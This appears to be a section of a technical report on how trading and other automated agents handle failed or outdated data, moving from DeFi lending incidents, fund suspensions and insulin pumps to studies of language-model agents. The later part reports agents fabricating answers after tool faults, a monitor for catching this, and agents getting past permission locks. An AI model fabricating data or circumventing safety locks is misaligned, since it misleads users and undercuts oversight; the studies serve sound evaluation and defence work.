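A halt that always permits an agent to reduce its positions can still let a wrong price trigger a sale. Selling half of 100 shares lowers the amount at risk whatever the price, but agents usually sell because of a price. If a feed reports $1.12 for something worth $2,200, an agent with a rule to sell after large falls will sell everything. The agent also has to know what it holds. If it believes it has 100 shares but has only 40, selling 50 leaves it owing 10. Some exchanges accept "reduce-only" orders, which can't take a position past zero.

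A halted agent should cancel its resting orders, because fast traders accept them only when the old price is wrong in the traders' favour. Many exchanges let an agent cancel every order with one command, but that would also remove the stop-loss. A stop-loss protects the owner during a halt only if the exchange holds it and triggers it from its own prices. Some agents instead keep the stop-loss in their own code, which sends a sell order when a new price crosses the stop level, so the protection ends as soon as the feed fails.

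An agent that ignores a margin call risks a forced sale of its position, often at a bad time, and it usually can't undo the sale. If it pays its broker by mistake, it can usually recover the cash. Because the call may be fake or the broker's own price may be wrong, the agent should pay only its known broker and only up to a limit.

### Compound's frozen ether market

Similarly, a lending protocol needs a price for some actions but not others. As described earlier, Compound's code needs a valid price before it approves a loan, a withdrawal of collateral or a liquidation. Repaying only makes a loan safer, and cursedid0l finds in *Compound V2* that the code checks only that the market exists before it accepts a repayment. A depositor whose tokens don't back a loan can also withdraw without a price check.

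On 30 August 2022, a faulty upgrade left Compound without a usable price for ether. ForkLog's *Compound temporarily freezes cETH operations due to protocol update error* reports that the upgrade replaced the protocol's price feed and that three firms had audited the code. OpenZeppelin explained, in a statement quoted in Rekt's *Compound Errors*, that the new code called a function that the ether market, cETH, doesn't have. The call failed, so every transaction that needed the price of ether failed too.

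The frozen ETH market on Compound held about $800 million. Gilbert, in *Compound ETH Market Frozen Due to Upgrade Bug*, reports that withdrawals and liquidations stopped while deposits continued. Borrowers could still repay debts and add other collateral, according to The Block's *Protocol upgrade accidentally freezes ETH on Compound for 7 days*. Nobody had planned this halt, but the code read prices only where it needed them, so the actions that stayed open were the ones that reduced risk.

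The halt was also confined to one market, an arrangement that Bloqarl defends on the grounds that price failures usually concern a single asset.

Compound was slow to resume because it could not override a failed price for a single transaction. It had to replace the price source, which required a vote and a waiting period of about a week. At 70 percent annual volatility, the typical price move over seven days is 9.7 percent. A borrower who owed 75 percent of the collateral's value, with a limit of 80 percent, would exceed the limit if the collateral's price fell 6.3 percent. Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin warned that such borrowers might face liquidation as soon as the fix took effect, and told them to watch their loans and repay or add collateral in time.

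Depositors had the opposite worry, since a large fall in prices could have left loans underwater with nobody able to liquidate them. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said no funds seemed immediately at risk, and OpenZeppelin (2022) reported in December that the incident had been resolved. A week without withdrawals is a serious failure for a lender, but less serious than the losses at Venus and Blizz, which kept lending at the last price from a feed that had stopped updating.

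### Liquity v2 shuts a market for good

Liquity v2, a lending protocol, is designed to halt a market permanently when its price feed fails. The protocol issues a dollar-pegged token, BOLD, against ether and two tokens that represent ether on deposit. Each kind of collateral has its own market, called a branch. According to Liquity's developer notes, a branch shuts down if a call to its oracle fails or returns a price that is zero or too old. A branch also shuts down if the total value of its collateral falls too far relative to its debt.

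If a borrower's transaction runs into a failed oracle, the program cancels the transaction. On a blockchain, cancelling a transaction undoes everything it did, so it can't also record that the branch is closed. To close the branch, someone has to call the price function directly, which anyone may do. Until then, the program rejects each action separately.

After a shutdown, nobody can open a loan, borrow more, change an interest rate, or add or withdraw collateral. Loans stop accruing interest, and borrowers can still close them by repaying in full. To clear the remaining debt, the protocol gives BOLD holders more than a dollar's worth of collateral for each token they hand in. The bonus is 2 percent in Liquity's user documentation and 1 percent in the developer notes. Only the developer notes list liquidations as allowed after a shutdown.

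These exchanges use the last good price before the failure, because no other price is available. Suppose that price was $2,000 per ether. Someone who hands in 100 BOLD receives 0.051 ether, worth $102 at that price. If the market price has fallen to $1,800, that ether is worth only $91.80, so nobody will make the exchange while BOLD trades near a dollar, and the debt remains. If the market price has risen to $2,200, the ether is worth $112.20, and the borrower whose collateral is used loses the difference.

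For the two deposit tokens, the developers proposed a better substitute price, which is the current price of ether multiplied by the token's own exchange rate. During normal operation, an attacker who inflated that exchange rate could borrow too much BOLD. Nobody can borrow after a shutdown, so the substitute is much safer then.

A false alarm does serious harm when the halt is permanent, so Liquity's provisional limits on price age are long. The ether feed should update at least once an hour, but its limit in the notes is 24 hours. At 70 percent volatility, a price that old is typically off by 3.7 percent. Until the limit is reached, the protocol keeps lending and liquidating at the old price, which according to the notes could permit undercollateralized loans and the liquidation of healthy ones.

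Liquity could tighten the limit if someone could reopen a branch after a false alarm, but the protocol's programs can't be changed, and Liquity's *Risk Disclosure* confirms that it has no manual pause or freeze. This protects users from a malicious or careless administrator, but it also leaves nobody to judge whether a feed has recovered.

A halt can easily block the wrong action. Mento, a later adaptation of Liquity v2, deliberately switches its oracle off at weekends. ChainSecurity's *Mento MentoLiquityV2 Audit* found that this can delay liquidations and that borrowers can't add collateral while the market is closed. A borrower who expects losses on Monday therefore can't add collateral on Sunday to prepare.

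### Aave's grace periods

Resuming can hurt users even when every price is correct. Aave, the lending protocol whose price cap misfired in March 2026, also runs on networks where a single operator, the sequencer, orders transactions. While the sequencer is down, market prices keep moving but borrowers can't repay. When it comes back, the new price arrives and liquidators' bots can sell the collateral before the borrower responds.

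Aave therefore blocked new loans and most liquidations during an outage and for a grace period afterwards. *Technical maintenance proposals*, on Aave's forum, gives the purpose as letting users add collateral or repay if the market had moved. The exception was for loans in serious trouble, which Aave measured by their health factor:

health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold / debt

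A loan can normally be liquidated when its health factor falls below 1. During the grace period, Aave allowed liquidation only below 0.95. With $10,000 of collateral and a liquidation threshold of 80 percent, a borrower who owed $8,200 had a health factor of 0.98 and time to repay. A borrower who owed $8,500 had a health factor of 0.94 and could be liquidated immediately.

Aave has since abandoned this check. BGD Labs' *[ARFC] BGD. Aave v3.7*, the proposal to remove it, argues that networks reported outages inconsistently and unreliably, and that a false report could block liquidations just when they were most needed. According to an earlier proposal on Tally, a site for voting on such proposals, one network's status feed updated only when the sequencer stopped or started, while feeds on other networks also updated every 24 hours as a routine check. A program that counted the grace period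 from the latest update would treat each routine check as a restart and block liquidations every day.

Aave notes that some of its markets may still run the older version. BGD Labs objects to unreliable outage reports, but that objection is weaker when the protocol's operators decide on the halt themselves and know exactly when it began and ended.

In late 2023, Aave prepared to reopen markets that it had paused deliberately. A proposal reproduced by Goverland explains that borrowers who couldn't repay during the pause would otherwise face immediate liquidation. *Grace Sentinel Recommendations* estimated that giving them three hours to repay would add about $2,000 of insolvent debt if the market moved by five times its usual amount in that time. The estimate assumed no new loans and was made during ordinary volatility, so it is a poor guide to reopening in the middle of a crash. But it does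 show that a grace period can add little insolvent debt, and that a protocol can estimate the amount before choosing how long the period should last.

### Property funds in March 2020

Many British property funds, which own offices, shops and warehouses, let investors cash in their units on any working day. The price of a unit depends on an independent valuer's estimate of each building. In March 2020, as the pandemic stopped most property sales, valuers began attaching warnings of "material uncertainty" to their estimates, and most of the large funds suspended dealing.

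Investors who cash in when the valuation is too high gain at the expense of those who stay, as with stale mutual fund prices. A mutual fund that holds Japanese shares can use index futures to correct its estimate of their value, but no comparable contract exists for an office block in Leeds.

The managers in March 2020 used their discretion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority had already written a rule for this case in *Illiquid assets and open-ended funds* (2019), but it did not take effect until 30 September 2020. Under the rule, a fund of this kind must suspend dealing if its valuer expresses material uncertainty about at least 20 percent of its assets, unless the manager and the depositary, a separate firm that safeguards the assets, agree that staying open is in investors' best interests.

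The threshold makes sense for a total made of many reads. One shop with a doubtful valuation in a fund of 200 buildings barely affects the unit price, so halting for it would do more harm than good. Summer.fi's vaults, which counted one failed investment at nearly full value, could have used a similar rule. But 20 percent would be far too high for a vault where an attacker can enlarge the doubtful holding.

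In September 2020, the surveyors' professional body ended its general recommendation to attach the warning, and funds started to reopen. Some investors had waited six months for their money, and others waited longer because a fund can have reliable valuations and still lack the cash to pay everyone who wants to leave. Aviva Investors decided in 2021 to close its UK property fund without reopening it.

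### Four states

An agent can combine these ideas in a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few states and moves between them by fixed rules. The version below suits a trading agent that reads a price every minute and treats any price more than three minutes old as stale.

| State | What the agent does | How it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Trades as usual | A failed read makes it suspect or halted |
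| Suspect | Sends no new orders and retries three times | One valid read returns it to normal; if every retry fails, it halts |
| Halted | Cancels resting orders, keeps the stop-loss, alerts the owner and goes on recording prices | The owner clears the halt, and the agent starts recovering |
| Recovering | Still sends no new orders | Five valid reads in a row return it to normal; one failure halts it again |

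The suspect state is for faults that often clear on their own, such as a timeout. The agent might retry after 10 seconds, then after another 20 and another 40. Widening the gaps gives an overloaded server time to recover, and adding a small random delay keeps thousands of agents from retrying at once. If the price has the wrong unit or two sources disagree, the agent should halt immediately, because a retry might pass by luck while the cause remains.

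A feed can also fail, recover and fail again, spending most of its time in the normal state. The flight computers on Qantas 72 had this problem when they received correct values between false ones. The agent should therefore count how often the feed becomes suspect and halt after, say, the third time in an hour.

Once halted, the agent stays halted even if the next read looks good. Engineers call this a latch. The agent has to keep its state on disk because many servers automatically restart a crashed program, and an agent that always starts in the normal state would clear its own halt when it restarted.

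Requiring five valid reads in a row protects against a source that is only sometimes wrong. If a faulty source sends a believable value half the time, it will send five in a row by chance about once in 32 attempts. Each read must have a newer source timestamp than the one before, since five copies of the same cached price amount to a single read. Even then, a source that always reports prices 10 percent too high with current timestamps can pass every time, so the owner should compare the price with another source before clearing the halt.

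The drawback of the latch is that the owner may be asleep when the agent halts. For the morning buyer, a halt from two until eight means missing one purchase at most. An agent holding a position that can keep losing money during a halt needs someone on call, or an outside stop-loss that limits the losses until morning.

### One outage, minute by minute

Suppose the agent holds 100 shares. It also has an offer to buy 20 more at $49, an offer to sell 20 at $51, and a stop-loss at $45 that the exchange holds.

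- 09:00. The read returns $50.00 and passes every check.
- 09:01. The read times out. The agent becomes suspect and retries, for the last time at 70 seconds after the first failure. Every attempt times out.
- 09:02. The agent halts. It cancels both offers, waits for the exchange to confirm, leaves the stop-loss alone and sends the owner a message.
- 09:06. The market price has dropped to $46. Had the offer to buy still been open, the agent would have paid $49 for 20 shares and lost $60 at once.
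- 09:09. The feed replies again, with a price of $50.00. The source time is still 09:00, so the reply comes from a cache and fails the age check.
- 09:12. The feed returns $46.20 with a current source time, and the second source agrees. The agent records the price and stays halted.
- 09:20. The owner reads the message, checks the price elsewhere and clears the halt, confirming $46.20 as the new reference for later checks. The agent asks the exchange for its actual holdings and open orders, in case the stop-loss sold the shares or a cancellation failed.
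- 09:25. The fifth valid read in a row arrives, and the agent returns to normal. It starts with smaller orders than usual.

The riskiest moment is 09:09. An agent that resumed as soon as its connection came back would offer to buy at $49 again and lose about $60 each time it renewed the offer.

The two original offers also stayed open for just over a minute while the agent was suspect. A more cautious agent would cancel them at the first timeout, but would lose its place in the exchange's queue after every brief network fault.

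### Commands that expire

The agent in this example was still running and could cancel its own orders. An agent that has crashed or lost its connection can't, so the commands it has already sent need to be safe without its intervention. The simplest way to ensure this is to give each command an end time.

OpenAPS, an open-source design for automatic insulin delivery, reads glucose estimates from a sensor on the body and sends commands to an insulin pump. When the pump has no other instructions, it follows a preset background rate. AndroidAPS's *How OpenAPS works* explains that the program calculates how much insulin to add or withhold, converts this into a temporary rate that would deliver the correction over 30 minutes, and repeats the calculation every five minutes when a new glucose reading arrives.

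Suppose the preset rate is 1 unit an hour and the program has to add half a unit. It sets a temporary rate of 2 units an hour for 30 minutes. If the glucose readings stop just afterwards, the program stops renewing the command, the temporary rate lapses, and the pump returns to 1 unit an hour. The user has received only the extra half unit. The same command without an end time, given at bedtime, would have added 8 units over eight hours, which could be fatal.

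Delivering no insulin would be a poor safe state, because a night without it is dangerous for someone who depends on it. The preset rate limits the risk of both too much and too little insulin, though it can still be wrong for a user who is ill or has just exercised.

LoopKit states the rule explicitly for Loop, another open-source system. If the program loses contact with the pump, the last temporary rate runs for at most 30 minutes before the pump goes back to its schedule. A commercial system, the mylife YpsoPump with the CamAPS FX app, has the same limit, and mylife Diabetescare says the pump also displays a warning that the user has to confirm. AndroidAPS's *Accu-Chek Combo Tips for basic usage* recommends an alarm when the pump has been out of reach for 31 minutes. That is just longer than a temporary rate lasts, so leaving the phone on a desk for a few minutes won't set it off.

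A trading agent can put an expiry time on each order. Some exchanges also offer a timer that cancels all of an agent's orders unless the agent keeps resetting it. The stop-loss, however, should stay in force until someone removes it, because it is meant to work when the agent doesn't.

### Why a warning is weaker than a block

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the amount into the field for the number of units, which created a basket worth $444 billion. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's Final Notice to Citigroup Global Markets (2024), some of the bank's controls blocked orders outright and stopped more than half of the basket. For the rest, the software displayed a pop-up with hundreds of warnings, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling through them.

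Almost $200 billion of orders then went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares gradually over the day. It sold about $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. The mistake cost Citigroup about $48 million, and two British regulators fined it a further £61.6 million. The Financial Conduct Authority criticized the bank for having no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket.

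A warning works only if someone reads it and takes it seriously. If a trader sees 50 warnings a day and 1 in 5,000 concerns a serious mistake, the serious one comes up about once every 100 working days, after thousands that the trader was right to dismiss. A block doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it also stops good orders, which gives staff a reason to lift it, as they did at Goldman Sachs in 2013.

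Regulators in the US and Europe require firms to block certain orders. US Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Goldman broke, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their controls must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look erroneous because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. With limited exceptions, the broker alone must directly manage these controls. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch by name.

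The EU's RTS 6, a 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The wording "any or all" allows a firm to build a switch that leaves its stop-loss orders in place. Cancelling orders doesn't close positions, so a firm that uses the switch still holds whatever it had already bought.

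RTS 6 also requires automatic limits on the price, value and number of units in each order. The limit on units matters when a price may be wrong. If the buying program uses a leftover default of $1 for an asset worth $2,200, it orders 1,000 units and calculates their value as $1,000. A $5,000 limit on order value lets this order through if it uses the same price, but a limit of 10 units rejects it whatever the price.

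The regulation requires a firm to count how often a trading strategy has run and to disable the system automatically after a set number of repetitions. The system stays off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. The firm may override its controls to send a blocked order only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorize it, so a trader who made a mistake can't dismiss the block alone.

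## What language-model agents do with failed and outdated tool results

In the examples so far, fixed code decided whether a price was good enough to act on. Many newer agents leave that decision to a language model, which reads the tool's reply as text and writes the next step.

### How a tool result reaches the model

A language model can't fetch a price itself. It can only write text, including a request that names a tool and the inputs for it. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes another request or an answer. The text that the model reads at each step is called its context:

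context at step t = instructions, request 1, result 1, request 2, result 2, ..., request t − 1, result t − 1

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, call a result stale if it is still in the context but differs from what the same request would return now. In their example, a coding agent for an online shop reads a settings file that sets the free-shipping threshold at $100. Someone then lowers the threshold to $50. When a user asks whether a $60 order ships free, the agent answers no, because its context still contains the old text and no sign that the file has changed.

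Tool results normally have no expiry date. Suppose a trading agent reads a price of $50 at 09:00 and its owner writes "go ahead and buy" at 11:00. Unless the tool or the harness adds timestamps to the conversation, the agent's context is the same as if the owner had replied after five seconds.

### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Researchers study how agents handle bad results by breaking tools on purpose, a method called fault injection. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, took 24 multi-step tasks from a public benchmark, in areas such as share trading, travel booking and file management. A layer of code between the agent and its tools either left everything alone or caused one of four faults:

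- The tool timed out.
- The tool disappeared, and the agent got a message that it was unavailable.
- The tool rejected a call as if someone had renamed one of its inputs.
- The call succeeded but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was 20 to 60 percent off or a list with an item missing.

Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with six models and analysed 1,694, excluding those where the fault never occurred. Kraishan used a separate model to classify whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This model received the tool call, the result and the agent's next message, but not whether there had been a fault. Its classifications matched a person's in 86 percent of 92 trials.

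| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The 58.8 percent figure overstates how often the agents recognized wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials where the call had worked. If they flagged wrong values by chance at that same rate, they recognized only about 44 percent of them ((58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8)). The same correction gives 88 percent for explicit errors.

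Agents noticed each of the three explicit errors in 91 to 92 percent of trials, even though the errors call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react to error messages more than to the content of a result. To notice a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else, for example by checking a fuel level against the size of the tank.

The wrong values had little effect on what the agents did. Runs with a wrong value ended in the same state as a clean run of the same task 60.4 percent of the time, while two clean runs matched each other 63.3 percent of the time. But this measure covers only changes to the environment, so it misses an agent that reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user. An agent that used a wrong price to size an order would place an order of the wrong size.

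Agents may also have raised fewer problems because their instructions were to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly. Agents instructed to stop and report might have flagged more of the wrong values.

Kraishan also added a line to the instructions asking the agent to check briefly whether each result was what it expected. Detection of wrong values went from 60.6 to 59.6 percent, which is no real change. He tested only one such line, on one pair of Claude models. In earlier work that he cites, a short warning did help models spot a faulty tool, but those models were judging a single result on request, not working through a longer task.

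### Partial data and false answers

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied the answers agents gave after a fault. They built 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault. Some faults could clear on a retry and others never did, but every task had another route to the right answer. Four models completed 2,100 runs with a fault, and a fifth model graded each final answer against the known result. An answer could be correct, an honest failure (the agent said it couldn't get the data) or a fabrication, the researchers' term for a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact.

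Fabrications made up 26 percent of runs for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four models, and 6 percent for DeepSeek-V4. The kind of fault made a bigger difference than the choice of model, as these results for six of the nine faults show:

| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
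| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, an agent had to add up a company's revenue. The tool returned only half the rows, and the agent reported a total of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. It added the rows correctly but assumed it had all of them, so "fabrication" is a harsh word for this mistake.

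The 38.3 percent figure probably understates the danger of partial data, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. In some of those runs, for example, the result had only one row to begin with.

Kaynar and colleagues found that when a fault never cleared, agents that repeated a visibly failing call at most once gave false answers in 20.7 percent of runs, compared with 7.0 percent for agents that repeated it three or more times. Retrying may not be the cause of the difference, since permission errors prompt more retries and are also hard to mistake for data. When the data was partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91 percent of runs.

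The researchers then tested the content of the reply directly. They kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned:

| Reply | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

An explicit denial cut false answers by more than half. Correct answers rose by nearly as much, while honest failures hardly changed, probably because an agent told that its data is missing looks for it elsewhere, and in these tasks it could find it. The benefit varied by model. False answers fell from 25 percent to zero for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37 to 33 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

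### Does reasoning help?

Kaynar and colleagues also ran the agents without chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The share of correct answers stayed the same, but false answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent overall and from 38 to 52 percent with partial data. Writing out the reasoning seems to give a model a chance to flag a result that looks incomplete.

Kraishan's results appear to contradict this. He compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, with ordinary models from the same family. The reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer of the faults, changed their next step 10.4 points more often and completed about as many tasks. But his ordinary models could still write a few sentences between tool calls, whereas Kaynar and colleagues removed even that. Both findings would make sense if a little written reasoning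 helps an agent notice a bad tool result and a lot more adds no further benefit.

Kraishan's finding is also the weaker of the two. It rests on three pairs of models, and only the Qwen pair showed a clear difference. One of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the harness never ran them.

In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, a short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value reduced false answers from 17.3 to 13.7 percent. It worked best when the tool returned an explicit error. After permission denials, for example, false answers fell from 15 to 6 percent. With partial data, they rose from 38 to 40 percent, because an agent that hasn't noticed the gap has no reason to apply the instruction.

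### A monitor for final answers

Kaynar and colleagues next added a monitor, which used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, together with ordinary code. Once an error had occurred, the model reviewed each step and could send the agent advice, for example to stop repeating a call that would never work. The monitor also checked the final answer:

1. Where the task called for a sum, average or count, code recalculated it from the rows that the tools had returned.
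2. Code checked whether the main values in the answer appeared in any tool result. If the answer contained no checkable value, the agent had to restate it.
3. The model checked whether the answer addressed the original question.

If a check failed, the agent got one chance to revise its answer. The monitor ran most checks in code because an early version, which asked the model whether an answer was fabricated, had worked poorly. Of that version's 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones.

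The finished monitor raised correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 percent and cut false ones from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. It added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent took about 11 steps. The benefit was doubtful for Claude Haiku 4.5, because false answers fell by 6.9 points but correct answers also fell by 5.7.

The monitor was weakest on partial data, where it reduced false answers only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. In the revenue example, the monitor recalculates the total from the rows the agent received, so it also gets $32,000 and the answer passes. The model's step-by-step review doesn't help either, because it starts only after an error, and a truncated result contains none. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault.

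To catch a truncated result, the monitor would need information that the result doesn't contain, such as the number of rows in the full table. The tool or the harness can get that number more easily than the model can.

### What the tool should return

These results are another reason for a read to return either a usable value or a refusal with no number, and a tool should refuse when its data is incomplete as well as when it is stale. For a price tool with a three-minute limit, the refusal might look like this:

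```json
{
  "ok": false,
  "reason": "No usable price for cbETH. The last update is 3 hours old; the limit is 3 minutes.",
  "next_step": "Place no order. Try again in 60 seconds or tell the owner."
}
```

The refusal leaves out the old price because a language model reads the whole reply and may use any number in it, whereas a program ignores fields it doesn't use. The `next_step` line is a reasonable addition, but these studies didn't test one.

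When a tool refuses to return data, the model can still look for it elsewhere. This helped in the experiments, because the researchers had made correct data available through another route. But a trading agent that gets no price from its usual tool might fall back on one from a week-old news article, even though nobody designed it to.

An agent may also be able to remove whatever is blocking a tool call. In the main experiment, the harness stopped agents from changing the permissions on a locked file. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed such changes, DeepSeek-V4 answered 81.9 percent of the permission-denied tasks correctly, up from 9.7 percent. The researchers counted this as a successful recovery because the lock was a simulated fault. But a lock set for safety would have produced the same error message, so a more capable agent may also be better at getting past deliberate locks.

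### When an old result needs a new read

A price produces no error when it goes out of date, so an agent that has one in its context must decide whether to read it again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests this decision with TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, from airline baggage rules, which rarely change, to a stock market's order book. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent can answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. There are three versions of each conversation, which differ only in how much time passes before the last question. In the fastest-changing scenarios, the gaps are about three seconds, three minutes and three hours.

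At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool in each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. A model's score is the average of how often it called the tool when people wanted a new read and how often it answered directly when they didn't. A model that always calls the tool scores 100 percent on the first measure and zero on the second, so it averages 50 percent, the same as guessing.

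Without times in the conversation, the best of 18 models scored just above 55 percent. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65 percent. The timestamps led most models to call tools more often, whether or not people saw a need. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when about the same amount of time had passed. The Qwen3 models included a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4 percent of cases.

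A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples substantially helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, but few other models. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses produced large gains in five small models, including in scenarios they hadn't seen in training.

TicToc measures agreement with people, who may accept some data that is too old. Many people would call a one-minute-old price current, but some trades need a price no more than a few seconds old. Code can enforce such a limit without relying on the model's judgement.

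### Knowing the date and ignoring it

A model may work out that its information is out of date and still not act on that knowledge. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated users who book an appointment, such as a medical check-up, and return to the conversation one or four months after the appointment date. The user then asks how to plan the evening. The agent can look up the current time, but its records still contain advice on preparing for the appointment and don't show whether the user went.

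In 346 of the responses, the agent had the current time and wrote out its reasoning. In 342 of these, it noted in its reasoning that the date had passed, but in 116 of those 342, its final answer still treated the appointment as upcoming. One agent observed that the check-up on 6 May was over, then told the user to note down the appointment details and try again tomorrow.

When the user's message included the current date, the agent treated the appointment as upcoming in 28 of 118 matched pairs, down from 71. With an added note that the appointment's date had passed, it did so in 0 of 123 pairs, down from 73.

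This effect is much larger than the one Cheng and colleagues found when they stated the elapsed time in each message, which added at most 4 points to a model's score. The difference is probably that a model told "two hours have passed" still has to judge whether that is too long, while a model told that the date has passed does not. The harness should therefore compare a price's age with its limit and write "this price has expired" into the context, rather than add a timestamp and rely on the model to work that out.

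The note had a side effect in 54 percent of the responses that followed it, where the agent used words suggesting that the appointment had taken place. Some of these responses were hedged, and the records didn't show whether it had. An agent that learns its order has expired could similarly assume it bought nothing, when the exchange may have filled part of the order first. A good note would add that the agent must check its holdings.

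### Removing old results from the context

The harness can also correct or remove an old result before the model reads it again. Concord, a system built by Liu and colleagues, does this for files. It records which file each tool result came from and monitors that file for edits. After a small edit, it updates the old text in the context. After a larger one, it removes the text and prompts the agent to read the file again.

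They tested it on 40 questions that agents had to answer from a set of files. Each agent first read a file containing a false fact, and the test then restored the true version without telling the agent. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 40 with different kinds of help:

| Help for the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
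| An alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A tool showing the changes, which the agent had to use before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models got every question right when the files never changed, so the errors came from the old text. The alert worked only if the agent then read the file again. In the GLM 5.2 runs, agents that did were right 17 times out of 18, while those that didn't were right 6 times out of 22.

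Concord scored perfectly on 40 artificial tasks, but it may be less reliable in ordinary use. The tested version detects only edits made through one particular tool, and it doesn't correct conclusions that the agent has already written down. If a trading agent reads a price of $50 and writes "buy 20 shares for about $1,000", replacing the price leaves that plan in place. A harness for a trading agent would therefore also have to remove or mark plans based on an expired price.

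### Old facts in an agent's memory

Some agents also store facts outside the conversation and search for them later, and the search can return an outdated version. Suppose an agent has stored a note that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later note that he rides for TotalEnergies. A question about his current team matches both notes about equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested 468 real facts that had changed over time and found that a standard similarity search returned an outdated version first for 53 percent of them.

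Putting the newest version first isn't enough if older ones stay in the results. Murshed compared two methods that always returned the same note first, usually a correct one. A small Qwen model answered 98.3 percent of questions correctly with the method that deleted outdated notes and 32.7 percent with the method that kept them.

When Murshed showed the year next to each note, the second method also reached 98.3 percent. Dates helped much more here than in TicToc because picking the later of two dated notes is easier than deciding whether a single note is too old. The dates also have to be right, which is a reason to delete outdated notes when an agent can't trust its timestamps.

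### How often to refresh stored data

Many company agents answer questions from copies of data that the company updates on a schedule. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) simulates a company that manages software licences and records every change. This record makes it possible to distinguish stale answers, which were true when the system last copied the data, from answers that were never true.

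An agent was asked 180 questions, either one day or 28 days after the system first copied the data. With scheduled updates on, it gave 7 stale answers after one day and 4 after 28 days. With updates off, it gave 7 after one day and 45 after 28 days. So a long-running system needn't give more stale answers if its updates keep running.

Data that changes quickly needs more frequent updates. If a value changes at random times and updates are frequent compared with the changes, then:

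share of time out of date ≈ update interval / (2 × average time between changes)

A price that changes every 70 days on average and is updated weekly is out of date about 5 percent of the time. A contract term that changes every two years and is updated monthly is out of date only about 2 percent of the time, even though the stored copy is usually much older. In the simulation, after 28 days with updates on, prices, which were updated weekly, caused all four stale answers, although the contract terms were the oldest data.

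The exact numbers matter less, because Singh and colleagues used a single model and simulated data. The maximum-age formula is a better guide for market prices, which change constantly, because a small price error may be tolerable.

### Trading on false information

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured how bad information affects trading agents' returns. It gave each agent $5,000 and replayed a month of real prices for shares in about 100 large American companies, including technology companies. One agent, which chose its own tools and steps, earned 7.81 percent without news and 11.59 percent (about $580) with real news. With fabricated news it earned 5.26 percent ($263), although every price it saw was correct.

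Checking prices would not have prevented this loss. The agent at one point held 77 percent of its money in a single stock when given fabricated news, and 80 percent when given real news. News of either kind therefore led it to take large positions, and the fabricated news led it to take worse ones.

A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order, earned 5.83 percent when given the same fabricated news and never held more than 19 percent of its portfolio in one stock. Its return was similar to the first agent's, but its largest fall from a peak was 1.0 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for the first agent. Yan and colleagues attribute its stability to the fixed structure, not to any ability to recognize false news.

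In another test, the first agent received false prices as well as false news. It bought heavily when the false prices crashed and sold everything when they recovered.

These results cover one month of trading without fees, and luck can easily account for a few percentage points of return in that time. The difference in concentration is more informative, because it shows how much of the account a single mistake could have put at risk.

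### Would stronger models do better?

Most of the models in these studies are not the strongest now available, and several are small or old:

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Kraishan | Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, two versions of Qwen3 |
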